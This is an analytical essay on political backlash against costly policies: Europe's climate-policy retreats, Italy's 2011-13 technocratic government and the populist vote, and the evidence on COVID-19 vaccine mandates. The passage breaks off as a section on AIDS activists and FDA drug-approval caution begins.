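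The ranking of climate change against other issues seems to have changed more. After the European election of 2019, 37 per cent of voters named climate and the environment among the issues that had made them vote, second only to the economy. In 2024 the cost of living and the economic situation came first, with just over 40 per cent each. A Green party may lose the vote of someone who is struggling to pay the heating bill, even if that person still considers climate change serious.

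High concern does not rule out a backlash either. People can think climate change is a serious risk and still think that government has done too much about it or has done it badly. The surveys do not measure what Wlezien's thermostat model calls relative preference, the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have. The drivers in Milan would have looked like committed environmentalists in a Eurobarometer poll, yet many of them voted for the party that opposed the ban.

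On the other reading, politicians and industry groups acted on a backlash they expected. The dates give this reading some support, because three of the retreats came before the European election. The German government weakened its heating law in 2023, the Commission dropped the pesticide regulation in February 2024, and the EU had removed the fallow requirement by May. Of the three EU measures, only the Nature Restoration Law was still undecided when people voted, and it passed eight days after the polls closed.

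Party competition can explain why politicians moved early. Jones and Youngs recount how the EPP went from climate pioneer to prominent critic of the Green Deal. Colgan and Genovese (2025), in *Global Climate Politics after the Return of President Trump*, observe that far-right parties such as Alternative for Germany have made climate scepticism central to their campaigns and put pressure on centre-right parties to do the same. A centre-right leader who fears losing 5% of the vote to such a party has reason to change position even if most voters have not changed theirs.

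In *Green Backlash and Its Consequences for Democracy and Policy*, Beacham (2025) hypothesizes that fear of backlash has been the main obstacle to climate policy. He argues that politicians expect a broad revolt, so governments have not adopted climate policies demanding enough to provoke one. The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can observe whether abandoned bills would have provoked a revolt.

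But European politicians had some evidence of opposition. They had watched the yellow vests stop a fuel tax in France and a farmers' party win the Dutch provincial elections, and by early 2024 farmers were protesting in tractors outside their offices. The most plausible account combines the two readings. A minority who bore or expected heavy costs turned against the measures, and politicians, who could see that minority much more clearly than the quiet majority, retreated further than general opinion required.

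### Fossil-fuel money and real grievances

Companies that lose from climate policy have good reason to make opposition look larger than it is. In *Green Backlash and Fossil Societies*, Mahdavi (2025) collects evidence, mostly from the United States, that the fossil-fuel industry has lobbied against climate laws, spread false claims about the cost of clean energy and sponsored sympathetic university research. One study he cites found that oil, farm-chemical and plastics trade groups coordinated their messages on the social network X and directed them at government agencies and the news media. Another found that oil and gas companies give more money to politicians who vote against environmental measures. Firms may be rewarding existing opponents, so this pattern does not by itself show that donations create new ones.

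There is less evidence for Europe. Jones and Youngs describe tightening links between far-right institutes and the fossil-fuel industry, and networks that also include populist parties, right-wing media and online communities. But they warn against treating the whole reaction as an elite project. Many people who object to wind farms, low-emission zones or mines for battery metals live beside them or pay for them, and telling them they have been manipulated makes them angrier at policymakers. In the disputes over pesticides and fallow land, farming was the most important organised interest.

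Mahdavi says the expectation of higher costs is perhaps the most common cause of backlash. He also reports little backlash in places where the oil industry might seem best able to stir it up. Residents of American oil and gas communities do not expect the energy transition to hurt them soon, and many residents of Basra, Iraq's refining centre, see it as an economic opportunity. American coal communities, which have already declined, are much more hostile to it. Industry campaigns can exaggerate a loss or direct blame for it, but they seem to achieve less where people expect no loss.

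Governments can also reduce the losses from a policy before anyone exploits them. Spain closed 28 coal mines without suffering at the polls, which Jones and Youngs credit to the financial support the government agreed for the affected areas. The government knew which areas would lose and could bargain with them in advance. By contrast, Germans who read about the draft heating law in early 2023 knew what it would require months before they knew how much help they would get.

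## Government by experts and the populist vote: Italy, 2011 to 2013

Governments that expect anger over a costly policy sometimes leave the decision to unelected officials such as judges, regulators or central bankers, a practice political scientists call depoliticization. It can protect a policy from the next vote, but some theorists think it also strengthens the populist parties that later attack the policy. Italy went further than most democracies in November 2011, when a cabinet with no party politicians took office to save the country from bankruptcy. Fifteen months later, a quarter of voters backed a movement led by a comedian who had campaigned against that cabinet and the parties that kept it in power.

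### From party consensus to protest

The argument begins with parties becoming more alike. The political scientist Peter Mair illustrates this with the Italian Communists in *The Challenge to Party Government* (2007). In January 1978 the US State Department publicly opposed letting them into government. By November 1999 their successor party was leading Italy's government, and Prime Minister Massimo D'Alema hosted President Bill Clinton at a conference on progressive politics. D'Alema told the conference that the most progressive thing the Italian centre-left had done was to put the national accounts in order and join the euro.

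Mair argues that the parties converged because investors could move their money abroad, EU rules limited deficits, and parties had lost many of the loyal workers and churchgoers whose wishes once kept them apart. In surveys from the 1960s to the 1990s, the share of Italians who identified with a party fell by about one percentage point a year.

Decisions then pass to bodies that parties do not control. Central banks set interest rates, agencies write regulations, and courts enforce treaties, as Dutch judges did over nitrogen. Voters find that a new government changes little. Yet it had become easier to vote a government out, even as its replacement became more like it. By Mair's count, voters could choose between two rival blocs in seven of 16 older European democracies in the 1950s and 1960s, and in ten in the 1990s and 2000s.

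Mair's paper ends with parties that people neither like nor trust. In *Demonising populists won't work*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2018) blames the rise of right-wing populist parties on a consensus between centre-left and centre-right that there is no alternative to neoliberal globalization. In Barcelona City Council's *Which future for democratic politics*, she writes that politics has become a technical matter reserved to experts, while voters can only alternate between centre-left and centre-right. One of her main examples is Jörg Haider's Freedom Party, which came second in Austria's 1999 election. Times Higher Education's *Chantal Mouffe* reports that she attributes Haider's rise to the long "grand coalition" of the country's two main parties. But party politicians ran that coalition, so Austria supports her claim about consensus better than her claim about experts.

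According to Caramani's *Will vs. Reason* (2017), populists and technocrats (people who want experts to govern) both believe that society has a single common interest, and both distrust the political parties that stand between the people and their rulers. They disagree about how to find that interest.

| | Party government | Technocracy | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the public interest? | Parties compete to define it | Experts work it out by reason | The will of the people reveals it |
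| Why trust those in power? | Voters chose their programme | They know more than voters | They are like the voters |
| What are opponents? | Legitimate rivals | Irrational | Corrupt |

Both therefore have trouble with ordinary disagreement. For example, a pensioner who objects to a cut has a competing interest, which parties exist to represent, but a technocrat is inclined to think the pensioner has misunderstood the problem.

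### The government of the professors

In November 2011 Italy had to pay 5.19 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years, and investors doubted that Silvio Berlusconi's government could repay its debts. Berlusconi resigned, and Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, replaced him without an election. Only the Northern League opposed the new cabinet in parliament. The main parties of left and right kept it in office but did not campaign for its policies. *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy* (Culpepper, 2014) argues that this left Monti with nobody to build support for his reforms.

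The government's popularity rose sharply when Mario Monti took over, and many Italians agreed that there was no alternative to harsh measures. His "Save Italy" budget of December 2011 raised petrol tax by a quarter, brought back a tax on people's main homes and let a delayed rise in VAT take effect. It also increased the retirement age for women in the private sector to 62, with further rises until it matched men's. Pensions above €1,400 a month would no longer rise with inflation, so if prices rose by 3 per cent, someone on €1,500 a month would miss out on the €45 increase needed to keep up.

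Monti said he would share the burden, but the state could tax some people much more easily than others. Eight months after the budget passed, its luxury tax on expensive cars, boats and aircraft had raised €92 million of the €387 million expected. The government's approval rating fell by 16 points between November and December. The three main union confederations went on strike together but won no concessions.

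Monti's power depended on the fear of bankruptcy, which faded. By March the gap between Italian and German borrowing costs was down to 3.22 percentage points. He wanted to open the markets of taxi drivers, lawyers and pharmacists to competition, but they obtained large concessions through their allies in parliament. He also tried to weaken Article 18, which required firms with more than 15 workers to reinstate employees they had wrongly dismissed. The public opposed the change by 67 to 29 per cent, and he softened the proposal.

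The pension reform also damaged the government's reputation for competence. It left some people who had already agreed to retire early with neither a job nor a pension. Italians called them the *esodati*, the exiled ones. The government first estimated their number at 65,000, but the state social security agency later put it at 390,000.

Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012, and Monti resigned. He then surprised the political establishment by running for election. In February 2013 the centre-left and centre-right coalitions each won about 30 per cent of the vote. Beppe Grillo's Five Star Movement won 25 per cent in its first general election, and Monti's coalition won 10.6 per cent. Culpepper notes that only Italians living abroad voted for Monti in large numbers.

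Voters rejected Monti more firmly than later governments rejected his policies. By 2016 most owners no longer paid the tax on main homes, and in 2015 the Constitutional Court struck down the freeze on pensions. But the coalition of Five Star and the Northern League, which governed from 2018, kept the main structure of the pension reform and added a temporary route to early retirement.

### Did the experts cause the protest vote?

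Austerity would have hurt any government in Monti's position. In May 2012 Italian consumer confidence fell to its lowest level since records began in 2001. Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa compared regions of several European countries across more than 200 elections, and found that cuts in public spending raised the vote for extreme parties and lowered turnout. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries over a longer period. They found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by an average of 30 per cent after financial crises, for example from 10 to 13 per cent of all votes, but did not rise in the same way after ordinary recessions. Five Star was not a far-right party, so that result applies to it only loosely. Still, voters in both studies turned to outsiders even though few of the governments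 were expert cabinets.

Other eurozone countries made cuts under party governments. In Ireland the governing party, Fianna Fáil, fell from 42 to 17 per cent of the vote in 2011, but the main winners were its established rivals. Portugal's older parties also kept most of the vote. In Spain, however, Podemos won about a fifth of the vote in December 2015, less than two years after it was founded. Austerity does not always produce a successful new populist party, and such a party can evidently succeed without an expert cabinet to attack.

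A defender of the theory could reply that foreign lenders and EU rules constrained all these governments, whoever was in office. In *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties*, Mair himself used Ireland's fiscal crisis to illustrate the conflict between voters' wishes and outside constraints. But counting such constraints as depoliticization makes the theory harder to test, because depoliticization would then be present in every crisis country and could not explain why they voted so differently.

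The results within Italy are more informative. The combined vote of the Democratic Party and Berlusconi's People of Freedom, the two largest parties that had kept Monti in office, fell from 71 per cent in 2008 to 47 per cent in 2013, which fits the theory. But the Northern League, which had opposed Monti from the start, also fell, from about 8 to 4 per cent, so opposing the experts was not enough to win votes. The League had governed with Berlusconi until Monti took over, and its founder, Umberto Bossi, had resigned as leader in April 2012 in a scandal over party money. Five Star had never governed the country, so it could attack everyone who had. The recession and the taxes probably created most of the anger, while the main parties' joint support for Monti helped a newcomer benefit from it.

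In 2021 Italy again turned to an expert, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who led a government of experts and politicians from nearly every party. Brothers of Italy, the one large party that stayed out, won the 2022 election with 26 per cent of the vote, up from 4 per cent in 2018. But it was already polling at about 17 per cent before Draghi took office, so being the main opposition can explain only the later part of its rise.

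### People who want more expert rule

People can vote for a populist party without opposing experts. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 38 countries, a median of 49 per cent said that letting experts rather than elected officials make decisions would be a good way to govern, and 46 per cent said it would be a bad way. A median of 78 per cent approved of representative democracy, so many people must have approved of both.

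Some people who support government by experts may care less about expertise than about getting rid of politicians. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* separates three parts of the technocratic attitude in nine European democracies: belief in expertise, elitism and hostility to politics. Populists share the hostility to politics. An Italian who mainly wanted the politicians gone could have welcomed Monti in 2011 and voted for Grillo in 2013 without changing their mind, especially as Monti had by then become a politician himself. Only surveys that followed the same people through both years could show how many did so.

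### The case for delegation

Delegation can make promises believable when politicians would be tempted to break them. For example, a government might promise 2 per cent inflation, and unions might accept pay rises of 2 per cent. If the government then lets prices rise by 5 per cent before an election, wages lose about 3 per cent of their value, so employers hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Next time, the unions expect this and demand 5 per cent from the start, so inflation is 5 per cent with no extra jobs. Unions have more reason to believe a promise of 2 per cent if an independent central bank, which does not face elections, sets interest rates. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and their analysis became a standard argument for independent central banks.

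Experts can also take a longer view. A flood barrier costs money before the next election and may not be needed for thirty years. Caramani describes the technocrats' complaint that parties follow voters too closely, because constant polling and media scrutiny reward quick results. Mair (2009), in *Representative versus responsible government*, treats the problem as a growing conflict between people's wish for a government that represents them and their wish for one that acts prudently and keeps its commitments.

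An expert cabinet is not necessarily undemocratic. Monti needed parliament's confidence throughout, and he resigned when a large party withdrew its support. Commentators called such governments a "suspension of democracy", but Pastorella (2015), in *Technocratic Governments in Europe*, thinks much of this criticism rests on wrong assumptions and traces the fair part to the wider decline of party government.

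The best Italian evidence for delegation comes from the European Central Bank. Monti lowered Italy's borrowing costs at first, but Culpepper thinks the bank's interventions from July 2012 probably did more than he did to steady them afterwards. The bank could act without asking voters in any country to approve a budget.

Central banking is a favourable case for government by experts, however, because most people want stable prices and can check whether they have them. Economists can estimate how far a deficit must fall to satisfy lenders, but their expertise can't settle whether pensioners, homeowners or taxi drivers should pay. In August 2011 the central bank's leaders themselves went well beyond interest rates when they wrote to Berlusconi's government urging changes to pensions and labour law. Such decisions impose losses on some people, who will want someone to represent them.

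### How delegated bodies keep public acceptance

It therefore helps if elected politicians set the goal and decide who pays, while experts choose the technical means. Parliament also needs a way to change the goal later. A central bank with an inflation target comes close to this arrangement, but Monti's cabinet had to make the political choices as well as the technical ones.

Experts who have to distribute losses can bargain with the people affected. Lamberto Dini, another unelected prime minister, reformed Italian pensions in 1995 with support from the unions and left-wing parties. His labour minister offered the unions "non-stop meetings". Monti said that the country was in no position to negotiate in that way. Earlier governments gained allies and learned of practical obstacles by bargaining, and Monti might have learned the number of *esodati* from similar talks before the law passed.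 But he had only weeks to reassure investors, and by 2011 the unions were smaller, older and more divided than in Dini's time.

*Responsiveness, support, and responsibility* (2018) argues that governments find it easier to act responsibly if they have been responsive to citizens. On this view, a government can build up goodwill by following public opinion where possible, then draw on that goodwill when it has to impose something unpopular. An expert cabinet that takes office in an emergency has no such record. The emergency gives it authority, but that authority fades as the danger seems to pass, as health experts also found during the pandemic. Monti kept governing in the style of December 2011 for the rest of his term, and his later reforms stalled.

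Even Dini's method left some groups worse off. The unions and large employers who supported the reforms of the 1990s protected their own members and shifted much of the cost onto small firms in the north and people in the south who relied on state spending. Those groups had lost their main political defenders when the old parties collapsed, but they found new ones in Berlusconi's coalition. After 2001, his governments reversed much of the improvement in the budget.

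## COVID-19 vaccine mandates

During the COVID-19 pandemic, as in Italy's debt crisis, an emergency gave experts unusual influence over what governments did. Infections and deaths led the news for months, and polls in 2021 found majorities in Canada, France and several other countries for requiring vaccination in at least some settings. Governments that made vaccination compulsory were therefore responding to a danger that voters already took seriously. But they put heavy pressure on a minority who did not want the vaccine, and they angered some people who wanted the vaccine but opposed compulsion. It is harder to determine how that pressure later affected trust, politics and people's willingness to take other vaccines.

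Mandates took several forms. Austria passed a general vaccination requirement for adults, with fines for those who refused. Many governments and employers required workers to be vaccinated to keep their jobs, especially in health care. Vaccine pass rules required proof of vaccination to enter restaurants, cinemas or stadiums, though some countries also accepted a recent negative test or proof of an earlier infection.

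Majority support for mandatory vaccination could shrink quickly. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, asked about 1,000 Germans at a time whether COVID-19 vaccination should be mandatory for everyone. In April 2020, during the first lockdown, 73 per cent were in favour. By late October, support had fallen to 41 per cent, although infections were rising again. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* followed 2,653 Germans over roughly the same months. The share who fully agreed to enforced vaccination for themselves fell from 44 to 28 per cent, while agreement to voluntary vaccination barely changed. Many people evidently objected to the requirement rather than the vaccine. *Attitudes on voluntary and mandatory vaccination against COVID-19*, another German survey, classifies them separately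 as "anti-duty".

### Agreeing and complying

Psychologists have long warned that compulsion can backfire through *reactance*, the urge to resist a demand because it feels like a threat to one's freedom. Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the United States with a survey and three experiments, reported in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*.

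In the survey, 86 per cent of 299 respondents said they would get the COVID-19 vaccine if they needed it to work, travel or go to school, but only 68 per cent said they would want it if they could have it free that day. The two questions differ in more than the requirement, so the experiments are better evidence. Participants imagined an employer who either required vaccination against a new disease or left the decision to them, then rated how likely they were to get the vaccine from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, the average was 3.90 with a requirement and 3.72 without one. In the last, which randomly assigned 606 adults to one version or the other, the averages were 3.59 and 3.36, respectively.

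Albarracin and her colleagues also measured how prone people were to reactance in general, for example whether they felt like doing the opposite when forced to do something. Requiring the vaccine did not lower people's intentions to get it even among the most reactance-prone, and even when participants read that only 30 per cent of their colleagues had had it. The one sign of resentment came in the last experiment, where reactance-prone people felt less morally obliged to get the vaccine when the employer required it (2.98 on a five-point scale) than when it was their own choice (3.29), but were no less likely to say they would get it.

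Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, asked the same 2,018 Germans three times between April 2020 and May 2021 how far they would agree to vaccination if the government strongly recommended it and if the government enforced it. Only 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination every time, but 16.5 per cent opposed enforced vaccination every time. Three quarters of those who always opposed enforcement had been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily in at least one survey.

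Some of the apparent changes of mind could have been careless answers. Schmelz and Bowles therefore worked out an extreme case in which nobody's view changed and every switch came from random answers. People would have had to answer at random about a third of the time to produce the observed figures. True opposition would then have been 5.9 per cent for voluntary vaccination and 30.1 per cent for enforced vaccination, a wider gap than the one observed.

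The American and German findings can both be right, because the researchers asked about different things. Albarracin and her colleagues asked how likely people were to get vaccinated, while Schmelz and Bowles deliberately asked about agreement rather than compliance. A bus driver who resents her employer's mandate but gets the vaccine to keep her job would count as a success for the mandate in the first study and as an opponent in the second. In her case, the mandate raises vaccination now but angers someone whose cooperation the government may need again.

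Sprengholz and colleagues tested whether such anger spreads to other vaccines. In June 2020 they asked 993 Germans to imagine either a compulsory or a voluntary COVID-19 vaccine and to rate their frustration and annoyance on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.44 for the compulsory policy and 2.54 for the voluntary one. Angrier people were less willing to get a flu shot, which would remain voluntary. Among people who disliked mandates, the researchers estimate that this anger lowered willingness to get a flu shot by 0.85 points out of seven, or by 0.70 if they had read why high vaccination rates matter. Among supporters of mandates, compulsion reduced anger and slightly raised willingness. These estimates assume that anger caused the reluctance, which the experiment could not test directly because it varied only the policy and the explanation.

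*COVID-19 vaccine mandates and their relationship with vaccination intention* (2024), a rapid review by Canada's McMaster Health Forum, covered 30 studies from five English-speaking countries. Most studies of reactance found that mandates provoked it, yet the overall relationship between mandates and intention to get vaccinated was neutral or modestly positive. Every experiment in the review used a hypothetical mandate.

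### What people did

Vaccination data show that many mandates raised uptake, at least for some weeks. Canada's ten provinces announced vaccine passes on different dates between 5 August and 21 September 2021, so researchers could compare provinces that had announced a pass with those that had not yet. Weekly first doses rose by about 66 per cent on average after an announcement. The increase began within a week, often before the pass took effect, and by the end of October the passes had led an estimated 979,000 more people to get a first dose.

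The estimates for France, Italy and Germany are less certain because each country introduced its pass nationally, leaving no region without one for comparison. They depend instead on projecting the trend from before the announcement. For Italy, the plausible range is 5 to 15 percentage points.

| Place and rule | Estimated change in share vaccinated |
|---|---|
| Canada, vaccine passes | +2.9 points |
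| Germany, vaccine pass | +4.7 points |
| France, vaccine pass | +8 points |
| Italy, vaccine pass | +12 points |
| US states, mandates for health workers | +2.9 to 6.0 points |
| US nursing-home staff, no testing alternative | +5.4 points |
| US nursing-home staff, testing allowed instead | +2.2 points |
| Nine US cities, indoor vaccine passes | No consistent change |

The figures for health workers come from *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers*, which found that the increase came in the first four weeks and then faded. Between 84 and 88 per cent of the workers were already vaccinated. The nursing-home figures come from research by McGarry and colleagues, reported in *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of 45 studies. They suggest that letting staff take regular tests instead of getting vaccinated makes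 a mandate less coercive but also less effective.

The nine cities are the main exception. Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates* quotes one of the researchers, Elijah Neilson, who points out that coverage was already high when most cities acted and that many of the people still unvaccinated were deeply hesitant. That can't be the whole explanation, because more than 80 per cent of eligible Canadians already had a first dose when their provinces announced passes, and uptake still rose. City rules are also easier to avoid, which probably matters too. Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* notes that people can avoid a city's rule by eating in the next town but have to cross a border to avoid a national one.

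People also threatened more resistance than they carried out. In one American survey in the McMaster review, 86 per cent of unvaccinated respondents said they would refuse a mandate from their employer. In another, 30 per cent of those who would refuse said they would quit. When New York City enforced its mandate, it fired 1,430 workers, less than 1 per cent of its workforce, according to the Mercatus Center. *Ethical and Legal Debates on Vaccine Infodemics* likewise finds that employers, including United Airlines, introduced mandates without mass resignations. Some respondents may have answered as a protest, so surveys probably overstated how many people would give up a job, though they could still have measured the anger accurately.

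### Boosters and flu shots

Lasting resentment of mandates might have led people to refuse vaccines that remained voluntary. Researchers at the University of Arizona and Furman University compared US states that imposed mandates, usually on groups such as state employees, with states that banned vaccine requirements. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* reports that they found no significant change in COVID-19 vaccination around the time of the mandates, but lower uptake of boosters and of adult and child flu vaccines in the mandate states.

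Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, used the same data and reversed the second result by removing one control, the state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. Comparing states with the same rate can mislead. Suppose two states both reach 70 per cent, one without a mandate and the other with a mandate that raised its rate from 64 per cent. The second state's residents are more hesitant about vaccines, so fewer of them will get a flu shot even if the mandate angered nobody. Comparing the two states would wrongly attribute this difference to the mandate.

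Without that control, uptake of boosters and flu vaccines was higher in the mandate states. Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates caused this, because states that adopted mandates differed in many other ways from states that banned them. The American data therefore neither reliably support nor rule out the claim that mandates reduced voluntary vaccination. Most studies of uptake are even less able to settle this, since they stop after a few weeks. For example, *Association Between State-Issued COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Administration Rates* followed states for only eight weeks after an announcement and warns against drawing long-term conclusions from its results.

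### The Ottawa convoy

In Canada, majority support for vaccine mandates held through an election but did not prevent a protest. Justin Trudeau's Liberals campaigned on mandates in September 2021 and stayed in office. The People's Party, which opposed mandates, won about 5 per cent of the vote and no seats. In January 2022 the government ended an exemption for truck drivers, so unvaccinated Canadian drivers returning from the United States had to test and quarantine. Most cross-border drivers were already vaccinated, and the industry's main association condemned the protest that followed.

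Hundreds of trucks reached Ottawa at the end of January and blocked the streets around parliament for three weeks. Supporters raised about C$10 million on one fundraising site before the site closed the campaign. Other protesters shut the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, the busiest trade crossing on the border, for almost a week. Like the yellow vests in France, the convoy attracted many people whom the original rule did not affect, and its organisers demanded an end to all pandemic mandates. On 14 February Trudeau invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since parliament passed it in 1988. Banks froze protesters' accounts and police cleared the streets within a week. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that invoking the act had been unreasonable.

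Several provinces dropped their vaccine passes in February and March 2022, but the rule for truck drivers lasted until the autumn. Provincial leaders said that the Omicron wave was receding and denied that they were giving in to the protest. Vaccines also did less to stop Omicron from spreading, which weakened the case for passes regardless of the protest. The convoy's effect on party politics is clearer. Pierre Poilievre, who had supported the truckers, won the Conservative leadership that September.

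Omicron also makes it hard to tell why Austria's general mandate ended. The law, which set fines of up to €3,600, took effect in February 2022 after months of large protests. The government suspended it in March, before fining anyone, and parliament repealed it that summer. Germany's parliament rejected a mandate for people over 60 in April 2022.

### Health powers and school vaccines

In the United States, courts and legislatures did more than street protests to limit mandates. In November 2021 the federal workplace-safety agency ordered companies with more than 100 employees to have staff either get vaccinated or wear masks and test weekly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule 6–3 on 13 January 2022. *Ethical and Legal Debates on Vaccine Infodemics* explains that the majority did not regard COVID-19 as a workplace danger, because people could catch it anywhere. The court allowed a separate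 mandate for health workers, so its ruling restricted one agency's powers but did not make mandates unlawful in general.

CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* describes an analysis of 3,574 state bills on vaccines from 2019 to 2023. The annual number rose from 386 in 2019 to 1,154 in 2021. The researchers classed 1,513 of the bills as anti-vaccine because they weakened mandates, widened exemptions, cut funding or made vaccines harder to get. Republicans sponsored 86 per cent of these. Only 138 of the anti-vaccine bills became law, compared with 377 bills that promoted vaccination, but a single law can remove a power that health officials would need in the next epidemic.

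The backlash later spread to school vaccine requirements that had existed for decades. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who thought public schools should require the measles vaccine fell from 82 per cent in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2023. Among Republicans it fell from 79 to 57 per cent. California announced a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for schoolchildren in 2021 and dropped the plan in 2023. In 2025 Idaho barred most businesses and public bodies from requiring vaccines, and Florida's government said it wanted to end every school vaccine requirement, though some are set by laws that only the legislature can change. In January 2026 the federal government, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a shorter list of vaccines it recommends for all children.

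Vaccination has fallen more slowly than support for requiring it. The share of kindergarten children with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from about 95 per cent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, according to federal data. The share with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent. These changes are small nationally, but unvaccinated children tend to live near one another, and a local gap in vaccination is enough for measles to spread.

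### Tracing distrust to mandates

Critics argue that mandates did lasting harm that the studies of uptake could not detect. Kevin Bardosh and colleagues warned in *BMJ Global Health* in 2022 that mandates and passes would damage trust, deepen political divisions and make people more suspicious of vaccines in general. Interviews in the McMaster review show how this could happen. Health aides in New York felt the mandate insulted their sense of duty, and some black Canadians said mandates recalled earlier coercion by the state. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* reports that vaccinations increased where US governors issued executive orders banning proof-of-vaccination requirements.

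Defenders reply that mandates saved lives and that the distrust critics blame on them has other causes. HealthDay's *State-Level COVID-19 Restrictions Helped Save Lives* describes work by the economist Christopher Ruhm, who found fewer excess deaths in states with mask and vaccine mandates than in states that prohibited them. He estimates that if every state had copied the ten most restrictive, the country would have had 118,000 to 248,000 fewer excess deaths over two years, or 10 to 21 per cent of the 1.18 million total. The estimate also covers mask rules and other restrictions, and cautious states may have had fewer deaths for other reasons.

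The timing partly supports the defenders, because American distrust of the vaccine and the political fight over it began before most mandates, which came in the summer and autumn of 2021. That March, 19 per cent of Americans in a government survey said they would definitely or probably not get the vaccine. *The shifting impact and response to COVID-19 in Florida* reports that the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, promoted vaccination at public events until that month. He and other Republican governors promoted it less or stopped after President Biden began to advocate it more actively in April. Most state legislatures meet early in the year, so the surge of bills in 2021 was largely a response to lockdowns, mask rules and the prospect of mandates.

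Confidence in vaccines also fell in countries that required few people or no one to be vaccinated against COVID-19. UNICEF reported in 2023 that the share of people who considered childhood vaccines important had declined in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic. One of the steepest falls was in Japan, which never made COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. England imposed a mandate only on care-home staff and soon withdrew it. The share of two-year-olds there with a first measles vaccination had already fallen from 92.7 per cent in 2013–14 to 90.6 per cent just before the pandemic, and it fell further to 88.9 per cent in 2023–24.

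Mandates therefore cannot have started the loss of trust, but they may well have added to it. The best evidence for this comes from psychological research, which concerns the people pressured to get vaccinated more than the public as a whole. To measure the effect on the wider public, researchers would have to track trust for years in similar places with and without mandates. By February 2024, the McMaster review had found only two studies of mandates and trust, both qualitative, and neither measured trust before and after a mandate.

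Some of the damage that critics attribute to compulsory vaccination may have come from governments breaking promises not to require it. The German government ruled out mandates throughout the three surveys by Schmelz and Bowles, then reversed its position in late 2021. Schmelz and Bowles think imposing a mandate after such a promise is especially likely to undermine trust. They found that people who trusted public institutions were more likely to move from opposing vaccination to accepting it, so a government that breaks its word to raise vaccination rates may find it harder to persuade those who are still unvaccinated.

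## AIDS activists against drug-approval caution

In the 1980s, people with AIDS in the United States complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, was keeping them from drugs whose risks they were willing to take. A strict law required the agency to be cautious, and it was widely admired for its caution. But between 1987 and 1992 the FDA relaxed its rules for drugs that treat deadly diseases, and some of its fiercest critics joined its advisory committees.

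### Thalidomide and the two errors

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Europe and elsewhere from the late 1950s, caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it for the American market, though *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 American patients took it in an unregulated trial. In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, as FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. The agency took that to mean at least two well-controlled trials.

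The political scientist Daniel Carpenter doubts that tragedy alone produced the law. According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's review of Carpenter's history *Reputation and Power*, the bill had stalled until a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter calls her refusal the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation for keeping people safe.

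In *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting define two errors a regulator can make: approving a product that should never have been sold, and rejecting or delaying one that would do good. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed. Another two-year trial would reveal the side effect if it exists.

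Approve now: 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 expected deaths from the side effect

Wait: 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented

On these figures, waiting leads to far more deaths. But the medical records of people killed by the side effect would name the drug, and their families could sue. The other 2,000 would look like ordinary heart patients, and their families would never learn that a drug could have saved them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, adds that approving a harmful drug is a self-correcting error, because the harm shows up in use, but withholding a good drug is not. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

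The calculation assumes that the drug works, but a regulator can find that out only from trials. Until the reports of birth defects arrived, Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide looked like a mistake that kept a good drug from patients.

### Victims who could speak for themselves

People with AIDS knew they were waiting for a drug, and many could say which one. A test for HIV became available in 1985, and someone who tested positive could expect to stay outwardly healthy for some years, during which they could campaign. According to *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), gay men also had organisations, money and some political influence, and their communities included many doctors, scientists and teachers. They were used to challenging medical authority, since doctors had classed homosexuality as an illness. They therefore met Patashnik's conditions for counter-mobilization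 much better than most patients do.

In the mid-1980s activists set up "buyers clubs" of questionable legality to import unproven drugs. They accused the FDA of paternalism for denying dying people the right to take a risk. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute responsible for AIDS drug trials, later agreed with much of the criticism. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he says that patients could get an experimental drug only by joining a trial, and that the FDA then took several years to approve it. In his view, this approach worked well for other diseases but not for HIV.

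### AZT and the protest of October 1988

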